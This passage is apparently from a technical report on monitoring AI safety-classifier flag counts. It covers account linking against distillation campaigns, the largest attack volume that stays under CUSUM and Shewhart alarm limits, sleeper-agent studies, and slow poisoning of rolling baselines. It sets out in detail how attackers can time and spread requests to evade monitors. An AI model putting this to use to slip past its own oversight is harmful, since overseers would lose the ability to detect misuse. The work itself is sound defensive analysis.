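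Flags spread across many accounts may still be concentrated in another grouping. If the attacker opened all 50 accounts that week, and accounts less than a week old usually produce 20 flags a day together, the chart for new accounts shows the full change of 11 standard deviations. The same is true of a topic chart if the requests concern one subject. The next table compares the six groupings, assuming the defender charts counts and the classifier flags at least some attacks.

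| Grouping | Dilution with harmless requests | Spreading across accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Resists | Fails, because each account has only one or two flags |
| Account age | Resists | Resists if the accounts are new, fails if they are old or stolen |
| Customer | Resists, but a very large customer's own flags can hide an attack | Resists if the accounts belong to one customer, fails if they belong to many |
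| Topic | Resists, and filler on other subjects isn't even in the group | Resists, unless the attacker disguises the topic |
| Language | Resists, for the same reason | Resists in rare languages, but attackers can switch to a common one |
| Classifier version | Resists, but an attack usually reaches every version | Resists, with the same drawback |

Attackers can change wording and language with almost no effort, but they need time or money to obtain old accounts or separate customer contracts. Groups based on account age or customer contract are therefore harder to evade than groups based on wording or language.

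Companies have described attackers spreading traffic across accounts on a very large scale, mostly in distillation campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. In June 2026 it told two US senators about another campaign, which it linked to Alibaba. The Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 reported in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) that this campaign used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily match. At the false-positive rate in the running example, such an account would be flagged once every eight days.

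These campaigns show that well-funded operators can obtain tens of thousands of accounts. They are weaker evidence about people who make harmful requests, because distillation requires far more queries than getting one dangerous answer.

### Linking related accounts

The best response to spreading is to treat accounts that probably belong to the same operator as one group. If the defender links the 50 accounts above and each sends ten requests a day, a group that size would normally have two or three flags a day, but this one has more than 50.

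In the campaign Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, accounts could be linked because they shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent traffic at coordinated times. In other cases, Anthropic linked accounts by network addresses and the technical details attached to requests. The content of prompts can also link accounts. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for careful data analysis seems harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

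OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that used manipulated conversations to extract the model's hidden reasoning without breaking into any database. In November, OpenAI reported that it now removes entire networks of accounts at once and bans thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI's stated aim is to make distillation slower and more expensive and to leave the operators with less data. That is a realistic aim for account linking in general, since an attacker can break the links by paying for separate cards, addresses and tools for each account.

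Links between accounts can be wrong, since students at one university may share a network address and a reseller's accounts can carry requests from innocent customers alongside an attacker's. A mistaken link does less harm in monitoring, where it wastes an investigator's time, than when it leads to a ban. The defender should choose the linking rules before looking at the flags, because analysts who search a list of flagged accounts for anything in common will nearly always find something.

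A company can link only the accounts that it can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that malicious users increasingly seem to combine several companies' models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises a September 2026 warning by three US security agencies about distillation. The agencies described requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok that reached the models directly, through cloud providers and through unofficial resellers, so each company's own charts covered only part of the traffic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to work together on detection through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud providers. This could help a company recognise accounts that another has already linked.

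## How much an attacker can do without raising an alarm

Grouping traffic and linking accounts make attacks easier to detect, but an attacker who knows the alarm rule can still keep the attack volume within every limit. The defender can calculate how large that volume can be. The method comes from engineers who protect water plants and power grids, and it starts by assuming the attacker stays undetected.

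### The worst undetected attack

The usual way to test a detector is to run attacks, count how many it catches and compare that with its false alarms. Cárdenas and Daescu, in *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*, argue that this works for equipment failures but not for attacks. A broken sensor's readings don't depend on the alarm threshold, while a capable attacker picks readings just below it. They propose finding the most damaging attack that would go undetected at each threshold, then plotting the damage it does against the false-alarm rate.

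Electricity theft, which utilities look for in smart-meter data, was an early application. It costs billions of dollars a year in many countries, according to Mashima and Cárdenas (2012). Cárdenas and Daescu write that this paper, *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, compared theft detectors, including a CUSUM and an EWMA, by how much electricity a thief could take without being caught.

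Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, used the same approach on a room-sized water treatment plant. Their CUSUM caught every one of the simple attacks they tried first. But an attacker who adapts to each threshold is never detected, so detection rates can't be used to compare detectors against one. The team instead compared the average time between false alarms and how far an undetected attacker could push the plant in a given time.

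In one experiment the attacker falsified a tank's level readings to make it overflow, which required a gap of 0.3 metres between the real and the reported level. The attacker knew the plant's physics, the test and the threshold. One detector judged each reading separately, as a Shewhart chart does. Undetected attacks could then spill a lot of water, unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. With a CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes was enough to prevent a spill. (That is still more than eight false alarms a day.)

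*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) reaches a similar result in theory. It compares a CUSUM with a chi-squared test, which also judges each reading separately. At false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the limit on long-run undetected damage is at least twice as high for the chi-squared test as for the CUSUM. The two limits are equal only if 63% of normal readings raise an alarm.

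Better predictions also limit what an attacker can do without raising an alarm. When Urbina and colleagues attacked the plant's acidity control, they needed more than five minutes to push the water below pH 5 undetected against their most accurate model of the process, but less than three minutes against either of the other two models. The equivalent for a flag chart is to predict weekly cycles in the count and subtract them.

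Unlike a water tank's sensor, which measures the thing that can go wrong, a safety classifier's flag chart counts the attempts that the classifier blocked. The defender therefore has to calculate both how many extra flags an attacker can cause without raising an alarm and how many successful attacks come with them.

### The limit on extra flags

Suppose first that harmless traffic produces exactly the same number of flags every day, so that the attacker can go right up to the limit. On a Shewhart chart the attacker can add three standard deviations a day, which over T days comes to

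3σT

On a CUSUM with allowance k and threshold h, the upper sum rises each day by at least the extra flags minus the allowance. After T days it is therefore at least the total extra flags minus kσT. If there has been no alarm, the sum is still at or below hσ, so the total can't exceed

kσT + hσ

The CUSUM limit holds however the attacker spreads the extra flags over the period. In the running example, with σ at 71, k at 0.5 and h at 5, the attacker can add about 36 flags a day, plus a one-time total of 356, without raising an alarm. Over 30 days, the limits are about 6,400 extra flags for the Shewhart chart and 1,420 for the CUSUM, even though the CUSUM raises fewer false alarms.

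In reality the number of harmless flags varies, and the effect depends on what the attacker can see. An insider who watches the chart live can add more flags on quiet days. The total number of harmless flags over 30 independent days has a standard deviation of about 390, so the CUSUM would keep even this attacker below about 2,060 extra flags in 19 months out of 20. An outsider can't see how many harmless flags there are, so has to leave a margin. Urbina and colleagues found something similar at the water plant. Falsifying sensor readings was easier to hide than tampering with pumps, because an attacker can't predict exactly what a pump command will do.

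The table gives the 30-day totals for both cases. For the outsider, it shows the steady volume that has about an even chance of raising no alarm all month.

| | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flags, noise-free limit | 6,400 | 1,420 |
| Independent flags, outsider with even odds | 2,100 | 1,070 |
| 3% variation between days, noise-free limit | 15,000 | 3,400 |
| 3% variation between days, outsider with even odds | 5,000 | 2,500 |

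The CUSUM is better in every row, but against an outsider it is better by a factor of two instead of four and a half. The 3% variation matters more against an outsider than the choice of chart does. If that variation comes from a predictable weekly cycle, removing the cycle cuts every limit by more than half.

### Attacks that raise a few alarms

These limits assume that the attacker never raises an alarm. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) distinguishes such "zero-alarm" attacks from "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms only as often as normal operation does. Without another form of detection, a hidden attack can do unlimited damage. A Shewhart chart in the running example has about one false alarm a year, so a single day with 50,000 extra flags would not make its alarm rate look unusual. This attack works only if the team dismisses the alarm, as it might if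 it judges the chart by its number of alarms or assumes that this is the year's expected false alarm.

A CUSUM alone also permits a fairly large burst. If the CUSUM starts at zero, an attacker can add 391 flags in one day without passing the threshold. Adding a Shewhart chart with limits at 3.5 standard deviations lowers the one-day maximum to 249. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) also recommends using further tests with a CUSUM-type detector, because a strict limit on false alarms requires a high threshold, which gives a stealthy attacker more room. It cites the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power system, which cut electricity to around 200,000 people, as a reason to plan for capable attackers. The attackers there showed that they could watch a system for long periods without being noticed.

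Another supplementary test, described in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020), adds one for each sensor reading above a reference point and subtracts one for each reading below it, regardless of how far the reading is from that point. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Bonczek and Bezzo reasoned that someone steering a vehicle off course has to keep pushing its sensor readings in one direction, even if each push is small. They tested the monitor together with a CUSUM in simulation on a ground vehicle.

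On a daily flag chart, a sign monitor with a threshold of 19 would give one false alarm on the upper side every 380 days. It would take 19 days to catch an insider who kept the count just above the baseline. An outsider who added 36 flags a day would push the count above the baseline on only about 69% of days, and the sign monitor would take about 48 days on average to detect this. The CUSUM takes about 37 days and has fewer false alarms, so the sign monitor adds little unless the defender is worried about insiders.

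### Setting the chart for slow attacks

Over long periods, nearly all of the CUSUM's limit comes from the allowance, because the attacker can use it again every day. A smaller allowance lowers the limit but requires a higher threshold to keep false alarms just as rare. The next table compares three settings, each with one false alarm on the upper side about every 938 days. The last column assumes the same settings on the lower side.

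| Allowance k | Threshold h | Most extra flags in 30 days | Most extra flags in a year | Average wait for an alarm if detection fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1,420 | 13,300 | 7 days |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 1,140 | 7,100 | 9 days |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 1,240 | 3,600 | 13 days |

Lowering the allowance from 0.5 to 0.25 looks like a good trade-off. An allowance of 0.1 looks even better over a year, but it requires a very accurate baseline. A centre line estimated from 60 independent days is typically off by 0.13 standard deviations, more than the allowance itself. If the true average is 0.1 standard deviations above the estimate, false alarms on the upper side come about every 245 days instead of every 938.

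Nuclear inspectors have long had to look for slow losses of plutonium. They compare a plant's records of what entered and left with what is in stock, and call any difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal because measurements are imperfect. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1%, the difference has a standard deviation of 80 kg, while the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one nuclear explosive. Someone could take that amount at once or a few grams at a time. Statisticians therefore adapted CUSUMs and other sequential tests to frequent material balances, so that inspectors would not have to wait for the annual one.

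Slow diversion is hard to detect because each day's evidence grows with the square of the amount diverted. If an attacker adds x standard deviations on a given day, the statistical evidence from that day is x²/2 on average, so a fixed total produces the least evidence when it is split equally across days. When the loss is spread evenly, the total for the whole period is the most informative single number, and the daily pattern adds no further information.

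A defender can use this result by checking the 30-day total as well as the daily count. With a limit 1.85 standard deviations above the average, this check has the same false-alarm rate as the upper side of the CUSUM and allows about 720 extra flags a month, roughly half as many as the CUSUM allows. But it can take a month to raise an alarm, and errors in the baseline add up over that time. The typical error from a 60-day baseline adds up to about 280 flags a month, more than a third of the 720.

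Even the best sequential test can't distinguish an 8 kg loss from an error of 80 kg. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, which don't depend on the material balance.

### From flags to successful attacks

If the classifier catches a share r of an attacker's requests, it misses an average of (1 − r)/r requests for each one it flags. The table applies this ratio to the noise-free limits over 30 days.

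| Detection rate for the attacker's requests | Missed attacks per flag | Successes within the CUSUM limit | Successes within the Shewhart limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 160 | 710 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,420 | 6,400 |
| 10% | 9 | 12,800 | 57,600 |
| 1% | 99 | 141,000 | 634,000 |
| 0% | – | no limit | no limit |

When the classifier detects 90% of attacks, the CUSUM chart works well. About 300 attacks get through in an ordinary month, and an attacker could add about 160 more without raising an alarm. At a detection rate of 10%, the same chart lets the attacker add 80 times as many. The limit on flags is the same at both rates, but at 10% it is a poor guide to harm.

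The defender can calculate the detection rate it needs from the number of successes it can tolerate. This is the rate for this attacker's requests, not the average over all attacks. If the company could accept at most 500 extra successes a month, the CUSUM would be adequate only if the classifier caught at least 74% of the attacker's requests, since 1,420 / (1,420 + 500) is 0.74. The Shewhart chart would require 93%, and with 3% variation between days, even the CUSUM would require 87%.

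A fall in the detection rate for existing attacks also lets an attacker send more attacks without crossing the limits. If r halves to 45% while attacks double to 200 a day, the flag count stays the same, but 3,000 more attacks get through in a month without using any of the 1,420 flags.

The number of successes still doesn't measure harm. One complete answer about a dangerous pathogen may do more harm than thousands of scam messages, and the tenth copy of an answer is probably of little use to the attacker. Urbina and colleagues advise designers to define how to measure the damage from an undetected attack on their own system. A defender could do this by calculating separate limits for each topic and deciding how many successes to tolerate in each.

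The limit on flags is more useful against attackers who are still looking for a weakness. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier generation of its classifiers, the people attacking them needed about 53,000 queries to find each serious vulnerability. If every failed query produced a flag, a search of that length would take at least eight months within the Shewhart limit in the running example, and about four years within the CUSUM limit. With 3% variation, those times fall to about three and a half months and 20 months. These are rough estimates, since many failed queries might not be flagged and an attacker might do most of the searching on another company's model. Still, a chart may delay the discovery of a working method by months, even if it can't limit how much an attacker uses the method afterward.

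### An attacker who knows the false-alarm rate

The 30-day limits depend on a particular chart. A more general question is how much an attacker could do under any chart, given how often its team can tolerate false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues showed, for discrete time, that an attacker who knows the average time between false alarms, γ, can make the detection delay grow in proportion to γ. But a long delay helps the attacker little if the attack has to be tiny.

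Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, calculated the damage, which they define as the size of the shift multiplied by the average delay. They assumed continuous observation, bell-shaped noise and a constant shift of μ standard deviations per unit of time. They also gave the defender the best possible detector, a CUSUM tuned to exactly that shift. Its performance follows from two formulas, where c is its threshold:

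time between false alarms = (2/μ²)(eᶜ − c − 1)

detection delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ᶜ + c − 1)

The defender chooses c so that the first formula gives γ, and the second then gives the delay.

The total damage is largest when μ is proportional to 1/√γ, and this maximum grows in proportion to √γ. Pushing harder reduces the total because the attack is detected much sooner. Pushing more gently also reduces it, because the detection delay can't grow much beyond γ, by which time a false alarm would have stopped the attack anyway.

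The table applies the formulas to the running example with γ = 938 days. It also shows the standard CUSUM, with an allowance of 0.5, at the same false-alarm rate.

| Extra flags a day | Best possible detector: average delay | Total extra flags | Standard CUSUM: average delay | Total extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 567 days | 1,130 | 741 days | 1,480 |
| 8 | 209 days | 1,670 | 377 days | 3,020 |
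| 36 | 30 days | 1,080 | 37 days | 1,340 |
| 90 | 7 days | 630 | 7 days | 650 |

In the worst case for the defender, the attack adds about eight flags a day, too few to notice on a chart that averages 5,090. Even a detector designed for this attack would allow about 1,670 extra flags before an alarm, and the standard CUSUM allows about 3,020. These totals correspond to about 190 and 340 successful attempts if the detection rate is 90%, and about 15,000 and 27,000 if it is 10%.

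In general, the minimum is about 0.77σ√γ extra flags. If the model's assumptions hold, no chart of the same daily counts can do better against an attacker who chooses the size and timing that are worst for the defender. To halve the minimum, the defender must accept four times as many false alarms or halve the standard deviation. Reducing the variation is usually better because it adds no work for reviewers. With 3% variation between days, the minimum rises to nearly 4,000 extra flags.

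In practice the defender is worse off, because they don't know the size of the shift in advance and have to estimate the baseline. The assumption of bell-shaped noise is less of a problem, because Ramtin and colleagues found that an attacker can also stay covert when the data are exponentially distributed, as the gaps between rare flags are.

### A monitor that can stop the system

All the limits so far allow the attacker to do more the longer the attack lasts, and a CUSUM's limit grows in direct proportion to time. A result from October 2026 gives a limit that grows more slowly, even against an attacker who can read the monitor's current value. In Proposition 1, Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers a deployment of H trials, each of which either produces a bad event or doesn't. The defender runs a mixture likelihood-ratio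 monitor with a single starting stake for the whole deployment. It compares a reference rate, p₀, with H higher rates evenly spaced between p₀ and 1, and p₀ must be at least as high as the rate of bad events without an attack. If the average likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, the defender stops the system permanently. Without an attack, the chance of this is at most α. For deployments of at least eight trials, the number of observed bad events above the reference rate can never exceed

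√(½H(log(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

Under the mixture monitor, the number of excess events an attacker can cause without raising an alarm grows roughly as √(H log H) for a fixed reference rate p₀, where H is the number of trials. The excess per trial therefore shrinks as the deployment gets longer. A single-rate monitor, tuned to only one rate above p₀, lacks this property because an attacker can stay slightly above p₀ without ever triggering it. For deployments of 100 trials, Singh calculated that the best possible attacker would cause about 14 excess events under the mixture monitor, whether the reference rate was 22.5% or 45%. Under the single-rate monitor, the attacker would cause 35 at 22.5% and 24 at 45%.

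Singh also tested the monitor live on AI agents, with an attacker that knew the monitor's rule and saw its current value. Each of 48 deployments had 24 tasks. Security violations averaged 12.00 per deployment without monitoring, 4.71 with the fixed monitor and 3.81 with the mixture monitor. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack.

Much of the reduction in violations came from stopping deployments. The mixture monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, and the average number of tasks executed fell from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. Stopping accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations prevented, and the rest came from a lower violation rate while the system was running.

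The running example has many more trials and a much lower rate. With 30 million requests, p₀ = 0.509% and α = 5%, the formula gives a limit of about 32,000 extra flags a month. That is five times the noise-free limit for a Shewhart chart, so the formula is useless here. Its leading term suits events that happen about half the time, but rare events vary much less. ε also rises to about 49.

The monitor is much better than the general formula suggests. Applying its stopping rule directly to these numbers gives a limit of about 2,000 extra flags, which is close to what a CUSUM allows. A defender using this method at low flag rates should therefore calculate the limit from the stopping rule, or simulate it, instead of using the general formula.

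The conditions behind this limit are hard to meet. The ordinary flag rate must never exceed p₀. If it varies by 3% between days, a safe reference rate would be about 6% above the average, and an attacker could use that gap to add roughly 9,200 flags a month before the chart showed any evidence of an excess. The monitor also needs trustworthy observations of the bad events. Singh counted violations that independent checks had verified, but a flag chart leaves out the attacks that succeed. The limit on flags therefore has to be converted into a limit on attacks using a detection rate.

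The third condition is that an alarm stops the system permanently. No company is likely to shut down a service with a million requests a day because its flag count rose by 2,000. If an alarm only starts an investigation, the attack can continue and the limit no longer applies.

Suspending a single account is more realistic. For an account that sends 4,000 requests and would normally have 20 flags, the general formula allows about 350 extra flags, but the monitor would stop the account at about 42 flags in total. The guarantee at α = 5% would still allow one honest account in 20 to be wrongly suspended, which is far too many. Reducing α to one in a million raises the stopping point only to about 54 flags. The reference rate would have to suit the account, since a security company's ordinary requests could draw more than 54 flags within days. The limit applies to each account separately, so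 an attacker with 1,000 accounts can cause 1,000 times as many extra flags unless the defender links the accounts.

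## Updating the baseline when attackers move slowly

All these limits on an attacker depend on the baseline staying fixed. On a real service, it goes out of date as users and their requests change. Suppose more programmers sign up and the false-positive rate drifts from 0.50% to 0.55% over six months. An average day then has about 5,590 flags. With 3% variation between days, the upper control limit is 5,595, so there is a false alarm on almost half of all days.

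The usual remedy is a rolling baseline, which recomputes the centre line and limits every day from recent data, such as the last 30 days. The chart then adjusts to the programmers within about a month of their arrival. But it also adjusts to attackers who increase their traffic slowly enough.

### Growth of 1% a week

Suppose harmless traffic stays the same but an attacker sends more harmful requests each day, raising the flag count by 1% a week. The days in a 30-day window are on average 15.5 days old, and the count grows by 2.2% in that time. Today's count is therefore only about 112 flags above the centre line, or two thirds of a standard deviation. As a percentage, this gap stays nearly constant because the centre line rises as fast as the count.

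| | Average daily flags | Rolling centre line | Rolling upper limit | Fixed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,090 | 5,090 | 5,595 | 5,595 |
| After 13 weeks | 5,790 | 5,670 | 6,260 | 5,595 |
| After 26 weeks | 6,590 | 6,450 | 7,120 | 5,595 |
| After 52 weeks | 8,540 | 8,350 | 9,210 | 5,595 |

After a year the count is 68% higher and still well inside the rolling limits. The attacker now causes about 3,450 extra flags a day, slightly more than a CUSUM with a fixed baseline would allow in a whole month. About 380 of the attacker's requests succeed every day if the classifier catches 90% of them, and about 31,000 succeed if it catches 10%.

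A formula from Helm and colleagues implies that the rolling chart, with limits estimated from only 30 days, gives a false alarm about every 160 days even when nothing changes. The attack raises the expected number of alarms in that year from about two to about four, an increase few teams would notice. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would pass its threshold in about four weeks.

A longer window slows the attacker down. With a 90-day window, the same gap of two thirds of a standard deviation corresponds to growth of only 0.34% a week, or 19% a year. But the chart takes three times as long to adjust to legitimate changes.

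### A simulation with slow and fast attackers

Helm and colleagues studied this problem in groups of AI agents that learn from one another. Five agents asked each other questions and stored the answers. Forty of the 50 questions had fixed answers, and the answers to the other ten changed from time to time, as a weather report does. At each step the researchers reduced all the agents' behaviour to a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart.

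One experiment compared fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, with rolling limits, calculated from the previous 200 steps. With no attacker present, the agents' normal learning moved the monitored value below the fixed limits and caused repeated false alarms. The value mostly stayed within the rolling limits.

The researchers then made one agent a sleeper, which behaved normally until step 400 and then replaced a growing share of its answers, up to 75%, with a preset phrase. When this change took ten steps, the rolling chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits drifted along with the number it tracked, and it raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

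They repeated the comparison 100 times each with no attack, an attack spread over 100 steps and an attack spread over 800 steps. To save money, they used a simple rule in place of the language model in these runs. The 100-step attack caused clear spikes in alarms with limits at two, three and five standard deviations. The 800-step attack caused fewer alarms at every setting, and at five standard deviations it looked almost the same as no attack. This is because the 100-step attack fits inside one 200-step window, while the 800-step attack spans four.

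Simulations with up to 100,000 agents gave less uniform results. In one, 100 sleepers spread their phrase to 57% of the other agents without causing extra alarms. In another, with fewer questions in circulation, a single sleeper reached every agent, but in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80%. A slow attack can therefore raise the alarm rate, but a defender would need a long record of ordinary false alarms to recognise the increase. These attackers all followed a preset schedule and did not react to the chart, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

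### Why a lasting change disappears

If the flag count jumps and stays at its new level, the gap between the count and the centre line on the first day equals the whole jump. Each day after that, another day at the new level enters the 30-day window, and the gap shrinks by a thirtieth of the jump. After 30 days, the window contains only days at the new level, and the chance of an alarm is back to the ordinary false-alarm rate.

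Helm and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The proof uses the fact that adding the same number to today's count and to every count in the window doesn't change how far apart they are in standard deviations. It assumes that observations are independent and that the change moves the level but not the spread.

A CUSUM has the same weakness if it measures deviations from a rolling centre line, because the sum can grow only while the change is still entering the window. In the running example, with 3% variation, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a lasting change must be about 1.1 standard deviations, or 180 flags a day, to push the sum over the threshold without random variation. Rolling baselines therefore hide a decline in the classifier as well as slow attacks. If the classifier stops catching attacks altogether, the count falls by only 90 flags a day. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline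 detects that failure in 33 days on average, but a 30-day rolling baseline has absorbed it by then.

Growth of 1% a week is slightly too fast to evade this CUSUM. The gap is 0.67 standard deviations, which exceeds the allowance, so the sum climbs. At 0.5% a week, the gap is only a third of a standard deviation, which is below the allowance, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. The CUSUM would still alarm by chance roughly every three months, but the flag count would be 30% higher after a year.

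### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues also prove that sleeper agents can shift the group's behaviour by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the chance of an alarm arbitrarily close to the false-alarm rate. The proof spreads a fixed number of bad answers over a longer and longer period.

This theorem holds only with enough sleepers and under several assumptions. Without an attack, the charted values must be independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The total effect must also depend on how many bad answers the sleepers give, however far apart those answers are. The researchers acknowledge that their own simulations violate the first assumption and that they did not derive the second. A flag chart doesn't depend on the second assumption, because an attacker adds to the count directly instead of persuading other agents.

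According to another theorem, a rolling chart tolerates legitimate change but misses slow attacks, while a fixed chart catches slow attacks but flags legitimate change. The proof establishes only the missed attacks on the rolling chart and the false alarms on the fixed one. A fixed chart can still miss a slow attack if the attacker stops just inside the limits.

Helm and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that every monitor faces this trade-off. The conjecture is hard to doubt for a monitor that sees only daily flag counts, because harmless growth and a growing attack can produce the same counts. A monitor that also examines requests or accounts has more evidence. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even with this richer data, but they call this an open question.

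### Earlier attacks on network monitors

Network security researchers faced the same problem in the 2000s. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that monitored a large American research network for floods of data meant to knock a target offline. Each week, the detector learned the normal traffic pattern from the previous week's data, excluding anything it had flagged as abnormal.

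An attacker planning a flood could first send junk traffic along the same route so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal, which is called poisoning. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, found that 4% more traffic on the route doubled the share of floods the detector missed.

*ANTIDOTE* also tested a gradual version of the poisoning attack, called Boiling Frog. When the attacker increased traffic on the route by 5% a week, the share of missed floods rose from under 4% to 50% in three weeks. An attacker who did all the poisoning in one week needed about 18% more traffic for the same result. At growth rates of 1% to 5% a week, the detector's weekly cleaning discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic, because each week's junk looked normal compared with the week before. Deleting alarm days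 from a rolling flag baseline would fail for the same reason.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the gradual attacks on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector didn't work consistently even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic like this should be the easy case for the detector, which makes its failure there more serious. The results are good evidence that weekly retraining is exploitable, but the exact percentages probably wouldn't apply to another system.

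Their defence, ANTIDOTE, changes the detector so that its measure of spread and its alarm threshold are both based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can't move far. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that the two detectors performed similarly on clean data. When an attacker added 10% more traffic within one week, the original detector became much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse.

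### How far an attacker can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly an attacker can shift a learned average. Their detector accepts any observation within a fixed distance of the average, then updates the average with it. The attacker's best strategy is to keep submitting observations at the edge of what the detector accepts.

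How fast an attacker can move the centre depends on how the detector treats old data. Let n be the number of observations in the original baseline and i the number the attacker has added since. If the detector averages all its data equally, the centre moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) times the accepted distance. If each new observation has a constant weight of 1/n, the centre moves by at most i/n times that distance. The table applies both formulas to a 60-day baseline with limits about 500 flags from the centre. It ignores noise and assumes the width of the limits stays constant.

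| Updating rule | Shift after 60 days | Shift after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past days | 350 flags | 990 flags |
| Constant weight of 1/60 for each new day | 500 flags | 3,070 flags |
| No updating | 0 | 0 |

Keeping all the old data slows the attacker considerably, but it also makes the chart slower and slower to adapt to anything else.

Kloft and Laskov found a much tighter limit for an attacker who supplies only a share ν of the observations. The expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) times the accepted distance, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies 5% of the observations, the limit is about 5% of that distance. The result assumes that the harmless observations keep their original average and that the detector keeps accepting them.

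This limit doesn't protect a chart of daily totals, because the attacker can add flags to every day's total. It could protect a baseline in which each observation is one customer's flag rate, because an attacker with a few accounts would control only a few observations. An attacker with thousands of accounts could still get past it, unless the defender linked the accounts.

### Ways to limit slow drift

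The simplest protection is to keep a frozen baseline alongside the rolling one. The rolling chart checks for sudden changes, and the frozen one shows how far the level has moved in total. The frozen chart will raise alarms after lasting legitimate changes, so it suits a weekly or monthly review better than an urgent alert.

A defender can also cap the total drift by letting the rolling centre line move at most, say, 5% from the last approved baseline. At the cap, the line stops updating until someone investigates. In the running example, the attack growing by 1% a week would push the line to a 5% cap after about 50 days, when the attack was adding about 375 flags a day. Kloft and Laskov analyse a similar rule, in which the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning if its false-positive rate gets too high.

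An attacker who stays just below the 5% cap can add about 250 flags a day indefinitely, or 7,600 a month, in addition to whatever fits within the rolling limits. A 3% cap would reduce this to about 150 a day and would rarely trigger by chance, but whether it is practical depends on how far legitimate traffic drifts.

Basing the limits on medians helps against bursts but not against steady growth. In the earlier example, where the baseline has 500 extra flags on ten of its 60 days, median-based limits have about a 14% chance of raising an alarm on a day when the attack returns, compared with 2% for ordinary limits. But if the count rises a little every day, no day stands out, and the median of the last 30 days lags by 15.5 days, just as the mean does.

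| Protection | Effect on growth of 1% a week | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day rolling baseline alone | 3,450 extra flags a day after a year | Adapts to attacks |
| Rolling baseline using medians | About the same | Less precise limits when data are clean |
| Frozen baseline with a CUSUM | Alarm after about four weeks, at 200 extra flags a day | Alarms after lasting legitimate changes |
| Rolling baseline with a 5% cap | Review after about 50 days, at 375 extra flags a day | Permanent room for about 250 extra flags a day |

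A frozen baseline or a cap seems clearly worth having, since either requires little beyond time for reviews. Neither can detect an attack that grows while false positives fall by the same amount.

### Accepting a new baseline

Sooner or later the frozen baseline will be too old to use. The defender then has to decide whether the new level is legitimate, and the chart can't answer that. A reasonable procedure is to keep the old limits in force during the review and approve new ones only after these checks:

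1. Find where the change came from. A rise that began with a product launch and comes mostly from its users has a plausible explanation. A rise spread over newly opened accounts needs more investigation.
2. Label a random sample of recent flags. If attacks raised the count from 5,090 to 5,590, a sample of 200 flags would contain about 21 true positives. If harmless requests caused the rise, it would contain about three.
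3. Measure the detection rate separately, with seeded test prompts and an audit sample that includes passed requests.
4. Compare the new level with the oldest usable baseline as well as the latest one. Four approved increases of 5% add up to almost 22%.

The second check can fail against an attacker who deliberately shapes the baseline. The attacker could send harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags, wait for the defender to approve the higher level, and then replace them with real attacks. Reviewers would correctly label the early requests as harmless. The first check is more likely to expose this because the requests still have to come from somebody's accounts. Sandoval and Topcu saw a related failure in a monitor of classifier scores, where the reference data came to include attack traffic after repeated campaigns.

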